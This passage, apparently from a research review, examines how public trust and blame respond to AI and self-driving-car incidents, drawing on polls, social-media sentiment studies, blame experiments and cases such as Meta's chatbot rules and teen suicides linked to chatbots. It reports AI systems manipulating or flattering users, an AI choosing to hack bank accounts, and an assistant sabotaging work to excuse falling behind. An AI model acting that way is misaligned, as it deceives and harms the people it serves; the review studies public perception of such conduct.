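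Later polls don't settle this. AAA changed its method in 2020 and warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the results were not directly comparable with earlier years. A separate annual survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reported in *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022), found only marginal changes in attitudes between 2018 and 2020. That counts against a large delayed recovery, but the survey began in 2018, so it has no earlier baseline for measuring recovery.

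Another approach is to ask people directly whether an incident changed their minds. BikePGH, a cycling charity, did this in 2019 in Pittsburgh, where Uber had tested its cars. *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* (Ogungbire and Pulugurtha, 2023) analysed 726 complete responses. Of these respondents, 263 (36%) said the Tempe crash had worsened their opinion of sharing the road with autonomous vehicles, 442 (61%) reported no change, and 21 (3%) said their opinion had improved.

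These respondents were not a representative sample, and people remember their past opinions poorly, so someone who always disliked the cars may well name the crash as the reason. Still, the answers show that a worse opinion is only loosely connected to fear. Of the 263 people who said the crash had worsened their opinion, 94 rated their safety around the cars at 4 or 5, where 5 meant "very safe".

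### Sentiment on Twitter

Tweets are dated, so researchers can afterwards compare those from the days before and after an unexpected event. There are usually too many to read, so researchers use sentiment analysis, in which software scores each tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

*Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) covers over 1.7 million tweets, found by searching for five keywords in the 15 days before and after the two crashes of March 2018. The share of negative tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46%. For tweets about Uber, the negative share rose from 19% to 30% after the Tempe crash, and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

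A 32-point rise is much larger than anything AAA found, but it is a rise in the share of tweets that are negative, which could happen without anybody changing their mind. If people normally post 1,000 tweets about self-driving cars in a fortnight, 140 of them might be negative. After a crash, those people might post as before, while others who had never mentioned the subject post 600 tweets about the death, all of them negative. The negative share would then rise from 14% to 46% (740 of 1,600 tweets).

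Software can also misclassify a neutral report. "Self-driving car kills pedestrian" will probably count as negative even if the person who posted it was only passing on the news and still wants a self-driving car. A sudden rise in negative tweets is therefore good evidence that people are talking about a crash, but weaker evidence that their attitudes have changed. Penmetsa and colleagues also stopped after 15 days, so their figures could not have shown a recovery that took a month.

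For *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024) collected more than six million English-language tweets about autonomous vehicles from 2012 to 2021. They removed duplicates, bots, tweets with links and tweets without an emotional word, which left 509,069. They labelled about 1,200 of these by hand to train software that scored the rest. In a test, the software agreed with the human labels 69% of the time. An algorithm that finds breaks in a series then divided the decade into a positive period, with an average score of 0.046 on a scale from −1 to +1, and a negative one, with an average of −0.121.

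Sauvayre and colleagues attribute the change to the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, and say the Tempe crash made things worse. They note that lesser accidents, such as a Google car hitting a bus in February 2016, had no such effect. But the algorithm put the break at 23 June 2016, a week before the news of the Tesla crash came out. Methods like this locate breaks only approximately, so a week's error doesn't rule out their explanation, but it weakens the support that the timing provides.

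Their percentages are also misleading. They report that sentiment fell by 81% after May 2014, when Google announced plans for 200 self-driving cars, by 358% after the Tesla crash, and by 137% after the Tempe crash. On the sentiment scale itself, these were falls of 0.100, 0.086 and 0.085, so the largest followed a product announcement rather than a crash. The Tesla percentage is so high because sentiment was already close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero inflates the result.

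Sauvayre and colleagues conclude that the damage was persistent, whereas an earlier study by Wicki found that the effect of accidents was transient. Both findings could be right. The 507,873 tweets came from 299,468 users, fewer than two each on average, so they show little about how any one person's view changed. People who got over the Tempe crash probably stopped tweeting about it, while committed critics continued. The conversation had also moved from Google towards Tesla, which drew more negative tweets, so part of the decline may reflect opinions of a different company.

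### Chatbots

A limited search found no survey that measured opinion before and after a reported chatbot incident. Pollsters may well have suitable data, since some interview people about AI every month and an incident will sometimes happen during their fieldwork.

One experiment comes fairly close to measuring how attitudes fall after an incident. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated a chatbot, then learned in a debriefing how it had tried to manipulate them, and rated it again. In the control group of 250 people, ratings of its accuracy fell by 0.98 points, a bit over half the normal spread between participants, and ratings of how much they intended to rely on it fell by 0.61 points. So attitudes can fall within minutes when people learn that a chatbot has misled them personally. But people who read a news story about an incident usually haven't been misled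 themselves, and the experiment didn't follow participants for long enough to see how soon they forgave the chatbot.

There is much more data on new models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums from October 2022 to December 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned and whether its author was positive, negative or neutral about them. For each new release, they compared posts from equal periods before and after.

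GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT, drew the worst reaction of any OpenAI release. The positive share of posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the negative share rose by 10.3. Some users felt they had lost a companion, while others complained that the new model had disrupted their writing or coding. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, many of these complaints became less common, although some narrower ones increased. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery that was "more about de-escalation than enthusiasm".

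A release differs from an incident because it doesn't necessarily harm anyone, the company chooses the date, and the people posting are mostly users who notice the change themselves instead of reading about it. The withdrawal of GPT-4o does resemble the disputed company decisions that can cause a backlash, but sentiment improved after OpenAI had changed the product, so we can't tell from the recovery how fast anger fades when a company does nothing.

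After Anthropic released Claude 4, the negative share on Reddit fell by 10.5 points, slightly more than it rose after GPT-5, mainly because a popular coding tool became widely available. Ordinary product news can therefore shift opinion there as much as a user backlash does.

The largest negative shift followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, when the negative share rose by 16 points. Posts that mentioned only DeepSeek's models rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and many of the newcomers were annoyed because they couldn't get the service to work. As on Twitter, different people were now posting, so we can infer little from their complaints about whether the earlier posters had changed their views.

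Reddit users are also more enthusiastic about technology than the general public, and the researchers warn against treating Reddit posts as a measure of public opinion. The comparison periods were long, with a mean of 104 days for Google's models. Some reactions lasted only several weeks, so averaging over these periods makes them look smaller than they were.

### A simple model of recovery

To see how much timing matters, suppose that an incident immediately lowers trust in a company by D percentage points, and that half of the remaining loss disappears every h days. The period h is the half-life. After t days, the remaining loss is

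drop(t) = D × (1/2)^(t/h)

In an invented case, trust initially drops by 12 points and the loss has a half-life of 10 days, so it shrinks to 6 points after 10 days, 3 after 20 and 1.5 after 30. The table gives the chance that a pollster would find a statistically significant drop by comparing a poll taken just before the incident with another taken t days after it. The chances are calculated for simple random samples of 1,000 people and trust near 50%, which makes the margin of error on the change 4.4 points.

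| Days after the incident | Remaining drop (points) | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | over 99% |
| 5 | 8.5 | 97% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 77% |
| 15 | 4.2 | 48% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 10% |

A pollster would need more than 17,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point drop that remains after 30 days.

The model can also be used to test explanations of real data. AAA found that 63% of U.S. drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles before the Tempe crash and 73% were about 19 days after it. If the crash caused the whole rise and the fear had the invented half-life of 10 days, the initial rise would have been about 37 points, so practically every driver would have been afraid the day after the crash. That is implausible, so either the fear fades much more slowly or the crash caused only part of the rise.

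Part of a loss may also be permanent, which is hard to distinguish from a slow recovery in a short survey. Tapiro and colleagues followed perceived safety for 43 days. If it had dropped by 12 points and the loss had a half-life of 60 days, about 7 points of the loss would have remained when the survey closed. About the same amount would have remained if 7 points were permanent and the other 5 had a half-life of 10 days. A year after the crash, the loss would be almost gone in the first case and still 7 points in the second.

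A run of reports close together, like those on the hacking incidents of summer 2026, could do more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread over a year. If each incident lowers trust by 12 points and half of the remaining loss is recovered every 10 days, monthly incidents leave less than 2 points of accumulated loss by the time the next one happens. With an incident every 10 days, the accumulated loss builds up to 12 points, and each new report then takes trust to 24 points below its starting level. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a new incident can't reduce the trust of people who have already stopped trusting the company.

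Most regular polls on AI run no more than once a month, and many run once a year. In the invented example, if the incident can fall on any day between two monthly polls, the second poll has only about an even chance of detecting a 12-point drop. An unchanged monthly poll is therefore weak evidence that the public didn't care. A low reading also doesn't prove that the drop lasted, since the pollster may have called two days after the story broke.

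Pollsters could measure these changes better, without interviewing more people, if they spread a month's interviews over every day and published the date of each one. An unexpected incident would then divide their sample into people interviewed before it and people interviewed after it, as the Tempe crash did for Tapiro and colleagues. Researchers would also need the right date for the incident. If they used the OECD monitor's late date for Anthropic's disclosure, they would start looking 33 days after the disclosure, when only 1.2 of the 12 points in the invented example would be left to detect.

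## Whom people blame: the machine, the user or the developer

A poll can show that trust fell after an incident, but it rarely shows whom people blamed. After the Uber crash in Tempe, one person might have blamed the software, another the employee who was supposed to watch the road, and a third the managers who sent the car out. The difference matters because people who blame the software may refuse to ride in self-driving cars, while those who blame the company may want it penalized.

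### What goes into a judgement of blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues describe blame as the result of several judgments. People ask whether a person or company helped to cause the harm and, if so, whether they meant to. If the harm was intentional, people consider the reasons for it. If it wasn't, they ask whether the person or company had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Foreseeability affects the judgment about ability, because nobody can prevent something they had no way of expecting.

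Suppose that Fennel, the invented company whose homework chatbot called a teacher an idiot, had never imagined such a reply. It caused the insult without intending to, and as a supplier to schools it had a duty to check its product. Whether it could have prevented this reply is debatable. If an email then showed that a manager had read similar replies during testing and released the chatbot anyway, that would settle the debate, even though the insult and the child would be the same.

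Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, put Malle's questions to 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. They read cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. They answered the questions yes or no for the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI, and then divided the fault in percentages.

Among parties who had caused harm without meaning to, one with both a duty and the ability to prevent it should get at least as much fault as one with only one of these or neither. In the second round of the experiment, this held for 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when participants gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, not far above the 27% from shuffling. The answers therefore predict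 who gets more blame much better than how much each party gets. Participants answered the questions just before they first divided the fault, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

These questions don't cover how severe the harm was or who suffered it. None of the experiments below varied severity alone, so the evidence on its effects comes from real cases, which also differ in many other ways.

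### Weaker outrage at algorithms

Amazon once developed a program to screen job applications, but scrapped it because it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies based on cases like this. In the main test of outrage, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human recruiter had rated women lower, and the rest read that a self-learning algorithm had.

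Participants' outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 for the recruiter and 61 for the algorithm. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42); researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 versus 75 for the recruiter), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

The researchers had first tested 240 people, found no significant difference and then recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But the gap appeared again in five further studies, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in the UK, so the true effect is probably modest. The effect did not clearly depend on who the victims were. Two studies of racial discrimination, with effects of 0.80 and 0.39, differed from each other more than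 the studies of age and sex discrimination did.

Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the result either. The effect was 0.34 among 155 staff of Norwegian technology companies, and the gap was widest among those who said they knew the most about AI.

It is less clear that companies benefit. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Beforehand, people were more outraged at a company that let an algorithm screen applicants than at one that used a recruiter (24 versus 11). Afterwards, outrage had risen less at the company that used the algorithm, but the two levels were not significantly different (65 versus 60).

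In another of the studies, 225 men rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination. The average rating was 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a recruiter had (d = 0.61). The researchers had told the men that the law required intentional prejudice, which strongly encouraged a lower rating for the algorithm.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) directly contradicts the finding that people are more lenient towards algorithms. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The conference abstract doesn't explain the discrepancy, although Bigman worked on both projects. If leniency depends on believing that software can't be prejudiced, it will be weaker among people who no longer believe that.

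### When customers stop making allowances

Marketing researchers have found similar leniency towards brands. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) told 251 adults that Fiat Chrysler had recalled 4.8 million vehicles over a cruise-control fault. Those who read that an algorithm had made the mistake rated the brand 4.59 on average, compared with 4.17 among those who read that employees had made it, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

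In another study, 157 people could donate part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement about a "Chinese virus". They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi then looked for conditions that would remove the leniency. They expected people to hold an algorithm more responsible when it seemed more human. In the table, a higher rating means a better opinion of the brand.

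| Error | Participants | Ordinary algorithm v. people | What changed | Changed algorithm v. people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investment firm lost clients' money | 372 | 4.25 v. 3.63 | The algorithm had a name, Charles | 3.74 v. 3.63 |
| Twitter showed users offensive tweets | 310 | 4.76 v. 4.20 | It learned from past data | 4.21 v. 4.20 |
| A university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants | 400 | 4.46 v. 3.99 | It rated personality instead of using test scores | 3.76 v. 4.28 |
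| A fashion retailer's stylists chose unsuitable clothes | 328 | 3.82 v. 3.37 | Customers chose the clothes together with it | 3.41 v. 3.48 |

In three cases the leniency disappeared, and in the university case it reversed. Another plausible explanation for the reversal is that people think a university should not let software rate applicants' courage and kindness, and so blame whoever decided to use it.

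Today's chatbots meet all four conditions. Many have names, all learned from data, they hold conversations, and people ask them for personal advice. So the findings on simple algorithms may not apply to a chatbot's developer. This is an inference, since the studies predate ChatGPT, and the Bigman studies are some evidence against it. The hiring algorithm in those studies was self-learning and still caused less outrage. Of the 737 participants, those told that the algorithm was humanlike thought it more prejudiced but were no more outraged.

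### Blame shared between user, AI and developer

Unlike a hiring algorithm, a chatbot or an AI agent has a user in the ordinary sense. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame all of them heavily.

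In the second experiment, with about 160 people, the researchers varied how much the AI had decided for itself:

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People shifted the blame to whoever chose the crime. Whether the AI had also picked the goal made no difference. This is surprising, because an AI that decides by itself to seek power sounds much worse than one that takes a bad shortcut to a goal it was given.

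The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose hacking. The person then received a blame score of about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. This fits the finding that people judge a human more harshly than software for the same act, but in their review of earlier work, Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human.

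The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. The 159 participants treated the developer as a major cause in both versions and thought it could foresee the harm better than the user could. Ratings of the user fell when the developer was included, while ratings of the AI hardly changed.

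Participants judged the two developers about equally, but the users may have affected the comparison. The developer who knew about the danger always appeared alongside a criminal user, and the careless developer alongside an innocent one. The result therefore doesn't establish that people consider knowing about a danger no worse than failing to look for it. The experiment also had no careful developer, so it can't show whether people would blame a company that had tested its system properly and been unlucky.

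Blame ratings out of 100 can add up to any amount, but a court awarding damages has to divide a fixed total. Under American law software cannot be at fault, so the court has to divide responsibility among people and companies. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign the share of fault they would otherwise give to the machine. In the first round, 36% of participants gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again.

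Three participants initially divided the blame for one case in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deploying company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was excluded, one of them moved its 15% to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which reduced the company's share.

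Nguyen and colleagues call this movement blame leakage and measure it in two ways. Absolute leakage is a − Δ, where a is the AI's original share and Δ is the rise in the company's share. For the third participant, that is 15 − (−10), or 25 points. Proportional leakage is the share the company would have had under simple rescaling minus its actual new share. Rescaling would have given the company 100 × 40/85, or about 47%, and its new share was 30%, so the proportional leakage is 17 points.

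Blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgements by the absolute measure, and in 26 of 95 by the proportional measure. The proportional figure is fairer, because someone who blames everyone more has not really let the company off. Some of the 26 may also have changed their minds between rounds. Even so, a fair number of people who blame a machine will go on to blame the customer, and a company that encourages talk of rogue AI could benefit from that in court.

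Users sometimes blame themselves without any such prompting. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed participants examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour and asked who was responsible. When the chatbot hid its reasoning, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When it flattered the user excessively, six blamed the user, and one of them complained that people "just blindly trust" it. Others saw the company's printed warnings as an attempt to shift responsibility. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the type of misbehaviour affects who is blamed.

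### Who answered for recorded incidents

Experiments show whom people would blame if they knew all the facts, but in real incidents the facts are often missing and the responsible party may be unknown. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the system's developer and deployer could be identified. They then read all the reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response.

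Members of the public going about their ordinary business suffered harm in 39% of the incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some overlap. In almost 45%, the same organisation had built and deployed the system, so there was one obvious party to hold responsible. In 9.4%, nobody knew who had built the system or who had deployed it, and four fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

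Developers and deployers rarely answered in public. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements from the organisation responsible, including Microsoft's apology for Tay. Other companies commented only when a journalist or regulator asked, and often blamed somebody else. When an algorithm that predicts sepsis performed badly in a hospital, for example, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

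Incidents with no known culprit were more likely to draw a response than those with a known one. Incidents with a single organisation behind them were 45% of the total but 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known culprit were 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. In one of these, pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their female classmates. Parents demanded that the school act, the police investigated, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

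Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised because they had nobody to hold to account. That is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they appear. When the developer is unknown, any response must come from someone else, such as a parent or a politician, so these responses differ in kind from those to incidents with a known developer. Editors also started tagging responses only in 2023, around the time deepfake incidents became common, so responses to older incidents may not have been tagged.

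The victim's standing may also matter. Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month when its technology harmed another organisation, but it responded to Tay's users with a blog post. This is only one pair of cases, but a company could plausibly take more trouble over an organisation that can fight back.

Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show how blame can shift from the driver to the developer when an accident was foreseeable. People usually blame the driver for accidents with driver-assistance systems. But after a Tesla in California hit a parked police car, journalists noted that it was the third reported collision of this kind with an emergency vehicle, and asked why the company could sell an unfinished system.

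### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, in which staff had set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

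Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman said the passages on children were mistaken and contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's staff had written the examples and several departments had approved them, so the company could only say that its own people had been wrong. It could have blamed a malfunction if a chatbot had flirted with a child unprompted.

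Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and by the end of the month 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version.

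The case is close to a pure test of approval, because the scandal was about what Meta had allowed rather than an injury to a particular child. But some of the anger was surely about a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man, whose story Reuters published the same day. He had a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real woman.

### Deaths of young users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had released a dangerous product that drew her son into a sexualised and emotionally dependent relationship and lacked adequate safeguards for when he talked about suicide.

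Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, so no jury has decided who was to blame for Setzer's death.

In the meantime, the company had added messages directing users to a suicide helpline, introduced a separate model for minors and, in November 2025, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

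Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. They later added an allegation that the company had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide.

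OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, it said that Raine had misused the product, broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits that month, some over other deaths by suicide. The Raine case was still pending in early 2026. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors.

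In Malle's terms, OpenAI was disputing causation and blaming the user. That defense might work reasonably well when an adult tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud. It is much harder to accept when the user is a distressed 16-year-old, because most people expect less self-control from a child and think a company has a greater duty to protect one. If ChatGPT did urge him to seek help 100 times, that suggests the safeguards were working, but also that the system had plenty of signs that he was in danger.

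### Leniency in the laboratory, anger outside it

Laboratory subjects mostly blame an algorithm less than a person, yet developers face lawsuits, official investigations and angry parents. One explanation is that people get angry when they learn of a human decision behind the machine. The best experimental support comes from a study in which Bigman and colleagues told 783 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against women. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the programmers. It rose to 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, almost the same as the 5.85 for a human recruiter who discriminated. When the programmers came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally, outrage was 4.96.

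But participants learned only about the programmers' workplace, not about any decision the programmers had made. The researchers acknowledge that dislike of the company may have influenced participants' other judgements. The Meta case is better evidence on this point, because Reuters had the decision in writing.

The timing of Garcia's lawsuit also weakens this explanation, because the suit drew wide attention before anyone outside Character.AI had seen the company's internal records. A family can't sue a chatbot, so to seek compensation it has to allege that people or companies did something wrong. Grief and anger may therefore come first, and the search for a decision to blame may come afterwards.

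A bigger difficulty is that every AI release is a human decision. If skipping a test also counts as one, as it seemed to for Carro and Lagnado's participants, then practically every failure has a human decision behind it, and the explanation can't predict which failures will cause outrage. It needs to be narrower to be useful. For example, people might be angriest when a company knew of a specific danger and accepted it, as Meta's staff did when they approved the rules on children.

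The laboratory results conflict with the public cases much less than they seem to. Subjects were less outraged at the algorithm than at the recruiter, but their outrage at the algorithm was still high, at 61 out of 100, and they were about equally angry at the two companies. They were also reading about rejected job applicants at an imaginary firm, whereas the public cases involve children, and in two of them a child died. The severity of the harm and the victim's age could explain much of the extra anger, even without any incriminating document.

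The famous cases are also unusual, since most of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined had no recorded response. Indifference may therefore be common outside the laboratory too. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the same chatbot and the same injured child to every participant but telling only some of them that managers had known of the danger. Carro and Lagnado ran a similar experiment, but they changed the user's conduct at the same time.

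## How one failure affects the view of other AI systems and companies

Three weeks after an Uber self-driving car killed someone in Tempe, drivers told AAA they were afraid when asked about self-driving cars in general, though only Uber's car had been involved. Researchers call it spillover when one company's or system's conduct changes people's view of others. People may think worse of AI in general, think worse only of the company's industry, such as robotaxis, or think better of a rival because it looks careful by comparison.

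These effects can occur together, and sales figures then show only the net result. The clearest measurement comes from ordinary cars. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) found that the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 also hurt BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. An earlier version of the paper put their loss at about 105,000 American sales, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the loss came from damage to their reputation and some from buyers giving up on diesel, while customers who switched to them from Volkswagen offset part of it.

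### From one AI to all of them

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour affects people's moral view of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described to some as a chatbot and to the rest as a person. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the neutral version, it followed procedure and downloaded software it needed for its work.

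Participants then rated the assistant, and either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general, on three scales from 1 to 7. Negative moral agency is how likely someone is to do wrong, such as by breaking the law. Positive moral agency is how likely they are to do good, such as by saving a person in danger. Moral patiency is how much they deserve moral concern, such as being treated with respect.

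The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. Each participant now rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows the average ratings of the assistant's own group after the immoral act and after the neutral one.

| Group rated | Negative moral agency | Positive moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 3.93 v. 2.74 | 4.08 v. 4.63 | 3.45 v. 3.82 |
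| Human assistants (first experiment) | 3.49 v. 2.67 | 4.40 v. 5.05 | 5.53 v. 5.89 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 3.61 v. 2.51 | 4.73 v. 4.95 | 3.65 v. 4.28 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.15 v. 4.05 | 4.50 v. 4.44 | 6.34 v. 6.59 |

(The paper prints 4.63 and 5.05 the other way round, but they fit its overall averages only in this order.)

Manoli and colleagues report that people thought worse of the misbehaving assistant in both experiments, as predicted. They also expected the bad opinion to spread to the assistant's group. It spread to chatbots, human assistants and AIs in general, but not significantly to humans in general, so that hypothesis failed for humans in the second experiment. They also predicted that the spread would differ between AIs and humans, which the first experiment didn't support on any of the three scales but the second supported on all three.

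The difference is most convincing for negative moral agency, where ratings rose by 1.10 points for AIs and 0.10 for humans. The results on the other two scales are less certain. The paper reports a significant 0.22-point fall in AIs' positive moral agency, but a fall that small would not be significant given the printed standard errors, so one of the figures may be another misprint. Concern for humans fell by 0.25 points, about 3.5 times the standard error calculated from the printed figures, so some spillover probably did reach humans on this scale, even though the paper's test did not detect it.

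"Double standard" is also a slightly misleading name for the result. AIs' reputation fell further than humans' did, but it started out better, and even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to do wrong (3.61 versus 4.15).

The second experiment changed the assistant's name, the size of the group and the number of groups each person rated at the same time, so it can't show which change stopped the spread among humans. Participants may simply have been sensible, because one dishonest human assistant is almost no evidence about eight billion people, while one chatbot may be quite good evidence about others, particularly if they run on the same model.

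### Algorithmic transference

People also generalise from ordinary mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read an article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had worked out her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake.

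The average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. The gap was almost the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 people (4.81 versus 4.30) and among 202 people with a background in technology (5.30 versus 4.78).

But these studies had no comparison group that hadn't read about a failure, so the gap might only mean that people already expected more mistakes from algorithms. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this by telling 502 other participants that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. The gap remained, at 0.55 standard deviations.

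The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as interchangeable. Psychologists have long known that people find members of other groups more alike than members of their own, and to humans, algorithms are another group. The 502 participants rated algorithms doing this work as more similar to one another than people doing it (5.60 versus 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap.

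A further study of 403 people tested the explanation by changing some participants' beliefs about how similar the algorithms were. These participants read that states bought their algorithms from different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common. The gap nearly disappeared in this group (4.64 versus 4.45) but not among the other participants (5.28 versus 4.39). This is fairly good evidence, although the message almost gave participants the answer.

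Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, also report that seeing one algorithm perform badly can put people off unrelated ones. A failure by one brand seems to affect views of other brands less. When Longoni and colleagues compared algorithms, people and brands directly in a study of 299 people, the expected chance of another failure was 5.14 for a second algorithm, 4.46 for a second person and 4.21 for a second brand.

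So it may matter a lot whether the public sees an incident as a failure of AI or of a company. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that customers often forgive a brand more easily when an algorithm made the mistake. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, a company that blames its algorithm protects itself but also does some harm to its competitors.

### Can people tell AI companies apart?

If spillover happens because AI systems all look alike to people, it should shrink as people learn to tell them apart. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough, since Longoni and colleagues found the same gap among technology experts, and scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference. People may need experience of particular products, which few have with driverless cars. More than nine in ten adults had never been in one by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of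 Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Most Americans also have no opinion of Anthropic or xAI, so they are unlikely to have a separate opinion of each company's safety.

Even people who use an AI directly may be slow to revise their beliefs about it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed by task. People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI's accuracy started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within each task, they revised their beliefs at about half the rate the evidence justified.

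Real accidents give a rough test of whether one failure affects views of other systems. The crash of an Uber self-driving car in March 2018 clearly hurt opinion of the whole technology. Comments on YouTube videos about autonomous driving turned sharply negative that month and then recovered, according to *YouTube AV 50K* (2018). On Twitter, the negative share rose by 32 percentage points for self-driving technology and by only 11 for Uber. That comparison exaggerates the spillover, because Uber was mainly a taxi service and many of the tweets about it presumably had nothing to do with self-driving cars.

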